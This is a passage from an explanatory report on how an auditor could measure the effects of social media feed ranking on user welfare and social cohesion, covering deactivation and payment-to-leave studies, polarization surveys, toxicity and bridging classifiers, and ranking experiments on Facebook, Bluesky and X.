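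The sample is large enough for national figures but less suitable for checking a single platform. Ignoring survey weights, a share of one in three among 1,965 people has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For a platform that a fifth of respondents use, the margin is almost 5 points, so the index would not detect most effects of a typical ranking change.

Answers to a question about whether someone has had any bad experience also depend on how long they spend on the app. If each hour brings a 1 per cent chance of a bad experience, independently of the other hours, someone who spends 20 hours a month has an 18 per cent chance of at least one that month. At 40 hours, the chance is 33 per cent. A ranking that doubles people's time could therefore almost double the share who report harm without making any single hour worse. Harm per person and harm per hour both matter, so the auditor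 should report both.

Questions about regret or loss of control get closer to the user's informed preferences. People can answer them on the day of a ranking change, for example by saying whether they stayed longer than they intended. Staying online longer than intended is one of eight criteria in a widely used questionnaire on internet addiction. The questionnaire counts five positive answers as addiction, though researchers still dispute whether such a disorder exists. Docherty and Biega compared the criteria with the data that platforms log and found that only two were likely to leave a visible trace. Even those traces are ambiguous, since a few weeks of little use followed by heavy use may mean that someone tried to quit and relapsed, or that they were travelling without a reliable internet connection.

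Reported regret has its own bias. People have heard for years that screen time is bad for them, so some may report regret because they think they should feel it. Behaviour offers a partial check on this bias. Stray and colleagues cite a study in which people who had gone without social media for a while, or who could set limits on their future screen time, used it less afterwards. This suggests that habit and poor self-control account for some use. But it does not show that ranking is the cause, since researchers have found similar signs of addiction to broadcast television, where everyone gets the same programmes.

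### Happier without the app, but unwilling to leave it

Economists often measure an app's value to people by how much money they would want for giving it up. Researchers draw the price at random so that people do best by answering truthfully. Suppose $50 is the least a student would accept to leave Instagram for four weeks, and she says so. If the researchers draw $60, she gets $60 and has to leave. If they draw $40, she keeps her account and gets nothing. Had she said $70, she would have missed an offer of $60 that she wanted. Had she said $30, she might have had to leave for $40, which she considers too little.

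The amount of money a person would demand to give up an app reflects everything they care about, including things no mood scale covers. But rich people may demand more than poor people even when the app matters no more to them, and the first price people see can influence their answer. People can name a new price immediately after a ranking change, but it won't reflect effects they haven't noticed yet.

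In an early large experiment, users' reported well-being and the payments they required to stay off Facebook supported opposite conclusions about its effect on their welfare. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their advertisements reached 1.9 million users, of whom 2,897 took part. Those who left reported higher well-being and spent more time with family and friends. Yet according to the World Happiness Report, people still demanded a significant amount of money to stay off Facebook for another month.

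People may have been mistaken about what Facebook did for them. They valued it less after the break, which fits that explanation. But those who left also knew less about the news, and somebody might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed. That choice would appear as a loss on a mood scale but as a gain on a measure of informed preferences.

The later study by Allcott and colleagues was far larger and also measured Instagram. Meta invited millions of users, and the main analysis included 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to leave for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The others got $25 to leave for only the first week, so both groups knew they were in a study of quitting. Comparing the groups therefore shows the effect of five additional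 weeks away.

| Improvement from deactivation (SD) | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Mood index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The Facebook result for the index is statistically solid. The Instagram result is significant on its own but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes the researchers tested. Quitting either platform significantly improved happiness but did not significantly reduce anxiety, so an auditor who had asked only about anxiety could have reported that quitting made no detectable difference.

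*Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the study, discusses the size of the effect. The average change across both platforms and all three feelings was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". That is a small change for any one person, but leaving Facebook improved well-being by about 22 per cent as much as psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve it by 0.27 SD on average. The figure for leaving Instagram was about 15 per cent. For a product with billions of users, an effect of this size would matter if it held for most of them.

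The study cannot establish how leaving a platform affects users in general, because fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed it, and it excluded people who would not leave for $25 a week. In an unplanned analysis, leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. An auditor could use this as a reason to study young women separately, but shouldn't treat it as an established difference.

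### Paying for everyone to leave

The usual payment question assumes that everybody else stays on the app. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to value TikTok or Instagram under three arrangements, each for four weeks. These are the average answers of students who used the platform:

| Arrangement | TikTok | Instagram |
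|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers have also offered other participants money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A user can demand $55 to leave an app and still be willing to pay for it to disappear. Let a be the value of using the app, compared with a world without it, and let b be the value of staying off it while everyone else is on it, compared with that same world. The payment a user demands to leave while everyone else stays is a − b. For TikTok, a is −$24 and a − b is $55, so b is −$79. The average user is worse off using TikTok than on a campus without it, but would be even worse off as the only person not using it. For Instagram, b is −$53. A standard valuation counts people's wish to avoid exclusion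 as a benefit of the app.

Some of this harm falls on students who don't use the apps. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of non-users in the TikTok study and 56 per cent in the Instagram study would pay something for everyone to leave. An audit that surveys only users will miss the harm to non-users.

The verdict on an app still depends on whether the auditor averages the answers or counts users. On average, Instagram users would pay to be rid of the app, but only 46 per cent of them would pay anything. The format of the question matters too. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the direct question produced the higher figure, 57 per cent against 46. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the two measures were highly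 correlated across individuals, so they rank users similarly by how much they dislike an app but give different estimates of how many dislike it.

To check whether students were simply expressing a dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. On average, students wanted money to give those up even if everybody else did too. Another possible objection is that students didn't believe a mass deactivation would happen. In the Instagram study, they put its chance at about 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely gave the platform an even lower value.

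Selection is a more serious problem. Only 57 per cent of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who love an app may have been more likely to drop out, which would make the average look too negative. Students may also feel more pressure than older users to be on the same app as their friends.

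Measures of user welfare also depend on what people would do instead of using a platform. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. Some of the students who would pay for everyone to be removed from TikTok may therefore have wanted their friends to join them on Instagram.

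### Quitting an app and changing its ranking

None of these experiments changed a ranking. Somebody who leaves Instagram loses the ranker, but also loses friends' photographs, advertisements and the chance to post. Stray and colleagues note that most studies of social media and well-being were not designed to separate the selection of content from everything else on the platform. Let W(A) be users' welfare under the current ranking, W(B) their welfare under an alternative ranking, and W(0) their welfare without the app. An auditor of the ranking wants to know W(A) − W(B), which equals

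[W(A) − W(0)] − [W(B) − W(0)]

A deactivation experiment measures how using an app with its current ranking affects welfare, compared with not using the app. It doesn't measure the effect of using the app with a different ranking. Suppose using the app with its current ranking lowers welfare by 0.06 SD. If using it with the alternative ranking would lower welfare by 0.10 SD, the current ranking is 0.04 SD better than the alternative. If using it with the alternative would raise welfare by 0.02 SD, the current ranking is 0.08 SD worse. To find out which is true, a researcher has to keep people on the app and change the order of the posts they see.

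Another reason for caution is evidence, cited by Allcott and colleagues, that Facebook worsened students' mental health as it spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so feed ranking cannot have caused that harm.

People who quit an app do not necessarily give up ranked feeds. Leaving Instagram cut the time people spent on it by 20 minutes a day but did not measurably reduce their total time on phone apps, because they switched to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of other apps, many of which also rank by engagement. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall.

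### Surveys that predict whether people return

Platforms need a measure that they can collect faster than mood and for every post. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta propose asking users how likely they are to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. They collected 63,708 answers across 18 countries, each about a video that the platform had just recommended. Other users said whether a video had been worth their time or matched their interests.

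The researchers then used behaviour and background to predict who would return to watch videos the next day, and their model was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 per cent, a large gain for one question about one video. Adding the answer about whether the video was worth the user's time made no difference.

Bakhshi and colleagues treat this result as a point in favour of their question, and it is one for a company that wants to predict visits. For an auditor, it could mean something different. If people return partly out of habit or fear of missing out, a good measure of welfare would not predict returns very well. A student who feels trapped on TikTok, for example, could honestly answer "very likely" every day. A platform that keeps only the surveys that predict returns may therefore discard those that measure something else, possibly welfare.

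The ranker moves videos up if they have a high predicted chance of a positive answer and down if they have a low one. The model that predicts the answers takes predicted engagement as an input, so engagement also affects the ranking through these predictions.

In a 14-day experiment, the new ranking increased sessions per user by 0.03 per cent, while taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent and reported content by 1.36 per cent. Users therefore seem to have got fewer videos they objected to, which is an improvement by most definitions, though reports, like sessions, are recorded actions. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-run effects on value to users, although the paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value".

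Companies rarely have a reason to separate satisfying users from retaining them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes another use of surveys in ranking, and presents feeling "truly tailored" to the user and encouraging repeat visits as parts of the same goal. An auditor could separate the two by asking people whether they expect to return and whether they would be glad if they did. Retention is a misleading measure of welfare for people who expect to return but would not be glad to.

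The settings people choose are also evidence of their considered preferences. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls them the most robust approach where the data exist, and suggests using the accounts people follow as a fallback. Only a fraction of users change these settings, so an auditor would learn very little about the rest.

### The case against individual scores

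Docherty and Biega object to scoring well-being person by person. They draw on scholars who doubt that people can reliably report their own happiness, and who consider the scores a product of Western individualism. In traditions that put more weight on duty and social harmony, someone might be living well without feeling especially happy. Well-being also depends on income, housing, race and access to health care. If a platform treats a low score as the result of poor self-control, it blames users for conditions they can't change. Heavy use may even be a way of coping, as in a study of gamers with high stress and low self-esteem, and taking the game away would not remove the stress.

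Part of this criticism applies less to a randomised experiment. Poor housing lowers scores in both groups, so the difference between the groups still reflects the ranking. But an average can hide harm when a feed helps people who are secure and hurts those with fewer other sources of company. An auditor should therefore choose the groups most likely to suffer before the study starts, and report their results separately. Comparing raw scores between countries would also be risky, because people in different countries may understand happiness differently.

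Docherty and Biega want designers to state openly which idea of the good life they are using. An auditor would do this by stating the definition of welfare beside the result. The comparison below assumes randomly assigned groups, and its response times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Closest idea of welfare | Responds to a ranking change | Reliability | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction scale | Life satisfaction | Months, if at all | Better with several questions than with one | Job, family and culture outweigh the feed |
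| Mood scale | Pleasure and pain | Four weeks or more | Alpha of about 0.79 for three questions | Faulty memory; news events |
| Mental-health screen | Freedom from harm | Weeks to months | Six questions reduce noise | Misses pleasure; averages hide rare cases |
| Experience sampling | Pleasure and pain | Days | Low for one answer, good for many | People skip prompts when busy or upset |
| Neely-style questions | Freedom from harm, plus some benefits | Weeks | Wide margins for smaller platforms | More hours mean more chances of a bad event |
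| Payment to leave alone | Preferences | Weeks, once users notice the change | Sensitive to the first price shown | Wealth; counts fear of exclusion as a benefit |
| Payment for all to leave | Preferences, including effects of others' use | Unknown | Differs from direct answers | Self-selected volunteers; hypothetical feel |
| Regret or loss of control | Informed preferences | Same day | Noisy for a single session | Guilt about screen time |
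| Intention to return | Preferences, mixed with habit | Same day | Predicts next-day visits well | Counts compulsion as value |

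## Measuring social cohesion

Welfare scores describe individuals, whereas social cohesion concerns how people get on with one another. Researchers have never agreed on how to measure it, but Schiefer and van der Noll (2017) found in their literature review, *The essentials of social cohesion*, that most definitions share three dimensions: social relations, identification with a place, and orientation towards the common good. An auditor of ranking needs narrower components, each of which a feed could plausibly affect and a survey could detect.

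### The parts of cohesion

Delhey, Dragolov and Boehnke (2023, *Social Cohesion in International Comparison*) compared five indices that researchers use to rank countries by cohesion. They judged the best to be the Bertelsmann Social Cohesion Radar, which Dragolov helped to build. The table shows each index's coverage of five parts of cohesion that matter in an audit of ranking.

| Part of cohesion | Indices that cover it | Instrument for an audit |
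|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | Radar, Afrobarometer index, World Values Survey dimensions | Generalised-trust question |
| Regard for other groups | Radar, World Values Survey dimensions, Cohesion Regimes Components | Feeling thermometer, social-distance questions |
| Cooperation | Radar and VALCOS, as solidarity and helpfulness | Games played for money |
| Perceived norms | None | Questions about what others think |
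| Restraint from violence | Three of the five, but only as respect for rules or social order | Questions about support for violence |

Social cohesion indices cover periods that are too long for an audit. The Social Cohesion Radar, for example, combines 58 indicators for Western countries over periods of four to eight years, during which a platform may change its ranker hundreds of times. An auditor can still use individual questions from the surveys that the indices draw on.

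### Questions and scores

On a feeling thermometer, people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Their affective-polarization score is the rating they give their own side minus the rating they give the other side. In an example from the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, someone who gives their own party 90 and the opposing party 10 has a score of 80. If that person lowers their own party's rating to 70, the score falls to 60, although they like their opponents no better. An auditor should therefore report both ratings as well as the difference.

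Answers also depend on whom people have in mind. Someone asked about "Republicans" may think of politicians, so a question about cohesion should specify ordinary supporters. For scale, *Election 2024 Report* found that after the 2024 US election, Democrats rated other Democrats at 75.9 on average, while Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3.

Social-distance questions ask how people would feel about contact with the other group. A typical one is "How comfortable would you be with a cyclist as a close friend?", answered from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very), and the score is the average of several such answers. These questions are closer to everyday life than a feeling thermometer, but the situations are hypothetical, and someone who says they would be comfortable may still avoid cyclists.

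In the generalised-trust question, respondents choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that one can't be too careful. Researchers usually report the share who choose the first answer. The question doesn't name a group, so someone who distrusts a particular group may well answer that most people can be trusted.

Researchers can measure cooperation more easily by observing it than by asking people about it. In a trust game, one player gets some money and decides how much to send to a second player. The researchers triple that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. If drivers send an average of $6 out of $10 to other drivers and $4 to cyclists, the $2 difference measures how much less they trust cyclists when they have money at stake.

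Questions about political violence produce very different figures depending on their wording. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, asked Americans about specific acts. Support ranged from 3 per cent for assault to 1.7 per cent for murder. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, asked whether "force or violence" was never, sometimes, usually or always justified to achieve each of 20 political aims, such as stopping police violence. Of the people surveyed, 35.6 per cent answered "usually" or "always" for at least one aim.

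Counting anyone who agrees at least once explains part of the gap. If 2 per cent of people endorsed violence for each aim, independently of their other answers, 33 per cent would endorse it for at least one of the 20. The actual inflation is smaller because people who endorse violence for one aim are more likely to endorse it for others. Careless answers can also inflate measured support. Holliday and colleagues dropped about 30 per cent of their respondents for failing an attention check. If only 5 per cent of a sample clicked at random and half the options counted as support, random clicking would add 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, more than the total measured support for murder.

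Changes in support for murder are also hard to detect because so few people support it. A researcher would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1.7 to 2.2 per cent. If a smaller study finds no effect, that is very weak evidence that there is none.

The last instrument measures beliefs about what the other side thinks. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) used a survey that asked Americans to guess how warmly a typical member of the other party would rate the respondent's party. The score is the true average rating minus the guess. If Republicans give Democrats an average of 20 and a Democrat guesses 5, the Democrat has overestimated Republicans' dislike by 15 points.

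This score can change even if nobody's beliefs do. The median error grew from 3.9 points before the 2020 election to 7.2 after it. On average, people's guesses became only 1.3 points colder, while the real ratings became 3.1 points warmer. An auditor who surveyed users before and after a ranking change could attribute to the feed an increase in error that came mainly from the other side's warmer ratings. As with mood scores, a randomly assigned comparison group avoids the problem, here because both groups are guessing the same true average.

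Beliefs about others are worth measuring because they can affect support for violence. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research among Jews and Arabs, most of whom opposed violence but thought the other group opposed it much less. Jewish and Arab citizens became more opposed to violence when researchers told them how strongly the other group opposed it. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* reports that You and Lee also reduced support for partisan violence by correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about how much their own party hated the other.

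### Whether dislike threatens democracy

Affective polarization is the most common cohesion measure in studies of ranking, partly because many researchers fear that people who hate their opponents will tolerate cheating or violence against them. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021), in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, argue that affective polarization weakens support for norms such as checks and balances. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* cites studies in which affective polarization predicts support for political violence.

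Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, doubted that dislike of the other party causes these attitudes, and tested this by changing how much people disliked it. In four of their five experiments, people played three rounds of a trust game as the second player. Some believed that a member of the other party had sent them a large sum, while others believed that one had sent them nothing. The fifth experiment corrected false beliefs about the other party and had people reflect on a friendship across party lines.

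Across 12,341 participants, Broockman and colleagues found that a generous partner from the other party greatly warmed people's feelings towards that party and made them less uneasy about contact with its members. The effect was equivalent to reversing three decades of change in affective polarization. But they found no evidence that it changed people's support for democratic norms or partisan violence, or how they judged their own representatives' votes.

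Broockman and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a quick effect of warmer feelings, but weaker evidence about a feed that makes people more hostile over several years. The researchers mostly reduced dislike and measured the consequences immediately, and they acknowledge both limitations.

The best experimental evidence on the other side comes from a nine-country study that the University of Bergen describes. Researchers told some participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common and asked them to list three similarities. Where this worked, it warmed feelings towards the least-liked party's supporters by 3 to 10 points. Participants also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles.

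Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that "too much polarization is dangerous", but the results were mixed. Support for aggression against opponents did not fall overall, and in Italy several attitudes got worse even though feelings toward opponents had warmed. Listing similarities might also directly make people more willing to grant opponents their rights, in which case the warmer feelings would not be the cause.

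The exercise had no clear effect in the United States, and Berntzen suggests that polarization there may be too entrenched for an experiment to reduce. However, the trust game did reduce polarization there, without changing Americans' support for democratic norms. The correlational evidence is also mixed. Holliday and colleagues found that the most polarized Americans were the most likely to support censoring partisan media, but the least polarized were the most likely to support political violence.

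A feeling thermometer is a reasonable measure of regard for other groups, which matters for cohesion whether or not it affects democracy. But an auditor who finds that a ranking lowers ratings by two points can't infer that it makes people more supportive of violence or less supportive of democracy. The audit has to measure those attitudes separately.

### Scoring posts instead of people

Surveying people is slow, so auditors and platforms often score posts with software such as a toxicity classifier, a model trained on human judgements of which texts are rude or abusive. Perspective, a widely used classifier, predicts the share of human raters who would call a text toxic, so a score of 0.33 means about one rater in three. It may give a low score to a polite post claiming that cyclists are thieves and a high score to posts in which friends swear at each other about football.

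Other classifiers detect division more directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) uses one that detects eight categories of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity. "Bridging" classifiers instead detect qualities such as reasoning, curiosity about another view or respect for an opponent.

A third approach uses readers' reactions. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* proposes ranking content higher if it is popular on both sides of the political spectrum. One simple score is the lower of the two groups' approval rates. If 90 per cent of drivers and 5 per cent of cyclists approve of a joke about cyclists, it scores 5. If 45 per cent of each group approve of a proposal for a safer junction, it scores 45. Averaging the two groups' rates would put the joke first, at 47.5 against 45.

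To validate any of these scores, an auditor first checks whether the software agrees with people. The eight-category classifier meets this standard, matching trained annotators about as well as they match each other. The second, harder step is to check whether showing people less of this content improves relations. The classifier has some support here too, because reducing such posts in a fixed feed lowered polarization in a lab. However, the review *Consensus or conflict?* reports that redesigned recommenders more often change what people see than reduce polarization.

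A classifier that passes both tests in the United States may still fail elsewhere. Scores for "the other party" only make sense if there is just one other party. With six parties, the auditor has to choose between the gap to the least-liked party and an average over all of them. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* compared measures in Belgium and the Netherlands and found that their relationship with the supposed consequences of polarization varied strongly. The important division also may not follow party lines, as in Britain after the Brexit referendum, where it ran between Leavers and Remainers.

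Promoting posts that two groups both approve of can harm a third. Drivers and cyclists may both enjoy posts blaming a Roma camp for thefts, and a ranker that rewards their agreement would promote those posts. An auditor should therefore check which groups the score leaves out, especially groups too small to affect it.

A classifier can miss more hostile posts in one language than in another, which distorts comparisons between them. Suppose that 10 per cent of posts are hostile in both English and a second language, and the classifier catches 80 per cent of the hostile posts in English but only 40 per cent in the other. Hostile posts would appear to make up 8 per cent of the English feed and 4 per cent of the other, so the second would look half as hostile. The auditor needs native speakers from each of the opposed groups to label a sample of posts in every language, and should report the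 classifier's error rates for each language separately.

During a violent conflict, accurate information may divide people. If only one side believes a true report of a massacre, ranking by cross-group approval will rank it low. Raters from the two sides may also disagree about whether a word is a threat, and averaging their labels would hide this. In these settings, an auditor should not treat less "toxic" or more "bridging" content as evidence of better relations without separate evidence from the people involved.

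### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady and colleagues tested three rankings on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of very active and extreme users. Participants answered surveys every week.

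The figures below compare the engagement feed with the chronological one. The more detailed figures come from a research summary of the team's *Nature* paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

| Measure | Effect of the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Posts seen that express moral outrage | About 37% more before the election, 79% more after |
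| Toxic posts seen | 13–17% more |
| Accuracy about which posts others find acceptable | About 5 scale points lower |
| Perceived dislike of the other party | About 4.5 points higher after the election |
| Enjoyment of Bluesky | Lower after the election |
| Users' own engagement with toxic posts | No significant change |
| Political sectarianism | Small rise, not significant |
| Extremity of views on issues | No detectable change |

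An auditor could truthfully report from this one experiment either that engagement ranking distorts people's picture of their opponents or that it has no detectable effect on how they behave. The conclusions of other experiments depend just as much on the choice of outcome. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) preregistered ten primary outcomes, of which three changed significantly. A seven-week experiment on X, described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), changed political opinions but not affective polarization. An auditor therefore has to name the main outcome in advance and publish the results for all the others.

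The researchers found no effect on behaviour, but they could rule out only large effects because so few people produced most of the data. Only 13.6 per cent of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, which is about 270 people, or roughly 90 per feed if the groups were of equal size. The most active 5 per cent of participants accounted for three-quarters of this engagement.

The effect on perceived norms is also harder to interpret than a drop in accuracy suggests. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people with the engagement feed thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Brady attributes this to the angry replies that toxic posts often attract, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. (The Northwestern release quotes him describing the opposite error, but the research summary matches Kellogg Insight's account.)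 A mistaken belief that others disapprove of abuse might discourage people from posting it. The belief that one's own network hates the other party is more worrying, given You and Lee's findings, so an auditor should report the direction of an error as well as its size.

The diversified feed made people more accurate about norms than the engagement feed did, and they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The diversified feed did not significantly change perceived animosity. Bluesky's users lean left, and the study covered eight weeks around a presidential election, so the same feeds might have different effects on another platform or in a year without a presidential election.

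### From individuals to the group

All the Bluesky survey results are averages of individual answers. Delhey and colleagues report a consensus that cohesion is a property of groups, not individuals. They criticise the makers of the VALCOS index for testing its structure on individuals' answers, because patterns in people's attitudes may differ from patterns among societies.

Suppose a town has 900 drivers and 100 cyclists, and each group rates the other at 50 on the thermometer. After a ranking change, drivers rate cyclists at 53, but cyclists rate drivers at 30. The average over all residents rises from 50 to 50.7, although the cyclists' view of drivers has become much worse. Reporting the two groups' ratings separately would show this.

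Averages also omit how people are connected. Two towns may have the same number of friendships and the same level of trust, even if no one in one of them has a friend from another group. Averages can also miss the effect of one person's behavior. A single driver who starts swerving at bicycles can frighten every cyclist off a road without changing the average driver's attitude.

For these reasons, an auditor needs some measures of the town itself. For each of its nine parts of cohesion, the Radar uses at least one indicator that doesn't come from surveys, such as administrative data or expert ratings. The auditor could count assaults on the road, or clubs and residents' meetings that attract both groups. Changing the feeds of a few hundred scattered residents would hardly affect these counts, so to support a claim about the town's cohesion, the auditor must compare whole towns, or at least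 whole neighbourhoods, under different rankings.

### Conflict that people need

A platform could improve many of these scores by hiding complaints. For example, cyclists might post furiously about a junction where drivers keep injuring them and the council does nothing. If a classifier marks those posts as toxic and the ranker demotes them, drivers see a calmer feed and may even feel warmer towards cyclists, but they never hear about the junction. Such a ranking would most harm the groups with the most to complain about.

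Disagreement is a normal part of democracy, and some hostility is reasonable. Someone who rates a violent movement zero on a feeling thermometer, for example, is not damaging cohesion. The stated aim of promoting cohesion is usually constructive conflict, in which people press their claims without threats or contempt.

Brady adds that hostile feeds silence many users, who fear being attacked. He told Kellogg Insight that his team's ranking makes no "top-down decision about content itself" and only limits the voices that dominate. But the Northwestern release describes the same algorithm as lowering the probability of toxic posts, which is a decision about content. Participants' own posting also did not differ significantly between the feeds, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a calmer feed brings out quieter users.

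An auditor can check whether a ranking suppresses grievances along with abuse. Raters from both groups would label posts that report a harm or ask for a remedy, however angrily, separately from posts that threaten or demean people. The auditor would then compare how many drivers see each kind under the old and new rankings. If drivers see fewer threats but as many reports about the junction as before, the ranking has preserved the useful part of the conflict. If the reports disappear too, the auditor should not count the lower toxicity as a gain in cohesion.

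## Running an experiment on the ranking

An auditor who has chosen measures of welfare and cohesion still needs to compare their values under different rankings. Researchers have done this with three kinds of experiment, which differ in how much help they need from the platform and in what they can change.

### Three ways to change a feed

In a platform-run trial, the company changes the ranker for a random sample of its users. It can alter any ranking weight, on phones as well as computers, and can recruit from its whole user base. Outside researchers depend on the company for permission, data, and an honest account of what else it changed during the trial.

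When a platform offers more than one feed setting, researchers can pay people to use a setting chosen at random. The researchers don't need the company's cooperation, and participants get the real feed on all their devices. But researchers can compare only the settings on offer, and they have to trust participants to stay on their assigned setting.

Researchers can use a browser extension to test rankings that no platform offers. The extension intercepts posts before the participant sees them and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores them and returns them in a new order. Scoring takes a second or more, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount. Otherwise they would also be testing the effect of a slow feed.

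| Design | Access needed | What researchers can change | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-run trial | The company's cooperation, or legal powers | Anything in the ranker, on every device | The company controls the data and may alter the comparison feed |
| Paid switching of settings | Participants' consent | Only the choice between existing settings | Some people switch back; settings differ in several ways at once |
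| Browser extension | Participants' consent and a desktop browser | The order and selection of posts | No phone apps; many people uninstall it; no access to the platform's full stock of posts |

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta and academics ran the best-known platform trials on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They gave some users a chronological feed, others fewer posts from like-minded sources, and others fewer reshared posts. None of these changes altered political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

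Another trial from the project appeared in July 2026. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, describes how the team removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Half of nearly 16,000 volunteers got this filtered feed for three months, and their exposure to such sources fell by about 70 per cent. None of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, including polarization. But the filter removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. The trial is good evidence that removing those posts makes little difference within three months, but it did not test the effect of reordering the rest.

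The chronological feed was a much bigger change, but it altered several things at once. It raised the share of political and untrustworthy posts, as noted earlier. It also reduced uncivil content on Facebook, according to IDDP's summary of the trial, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). If one of these changes raised polarization and another lowered it, the total effect could be close to zero. People also moved some of their time to TikTok, YouTube and other sites, as Fortune (2023) reported, so the trial partly compared Meta's ranking with other companies' ranked feeds.

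In *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study*, AlgorithmWatch finds it unsurprising that people reported no significant change in their attitudes over only three months. This is a fair caution about deeply held opinions. But a later trial on X changed feelings towards the other party within ten days, so three months is long enough for some ranking changes to have an effect.

A more damaging criticism concerns the comparison group. The chronological-feed trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. After the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ordinary feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the published study did not report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views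 fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the trial.

The 70 per cent rise in untrustworthy content that Facebook users saw with the chronological feed means the ranked feed's share was about 41 per cent smaller. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed would contain 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24 per cent throughout the trial, Meta's normal ranker would have shown about 78, and the gap would have been 22 per cent. The measures came nearly halfway through the trial, so the true gap is probably between 22 and 41 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

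The criticism applies most directly to what people saw. For polarization, the trial spent more than half its length comparing the chronological feed with a feed that Meta was trying to calm. If Meta's usual ranking was more divisive than the emergency version, the trial would have missed some of the harm. Nobody outside Meta can calculate how much, because the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public. *Science*, which had published the study, wrote in an editorial that the measures may have swayed the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

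An auditor who runs a trial with a platform should therefore insist on a dated log of every change to the comparison ranker. The 2020 project's independent evaluator called its arrangement with Meta "independence by permission". The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their text, but neither safeguard would have revealed a change that the company did not mention.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

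In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested, without X's help, the narrower hypothesis that feeds polarize people through posts that express hostility to opponents or contempt for democratic rules. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. Using the classifier described earlier, they flagged any political post that fitted at least four of its eight categories. At the start, flagged posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw.

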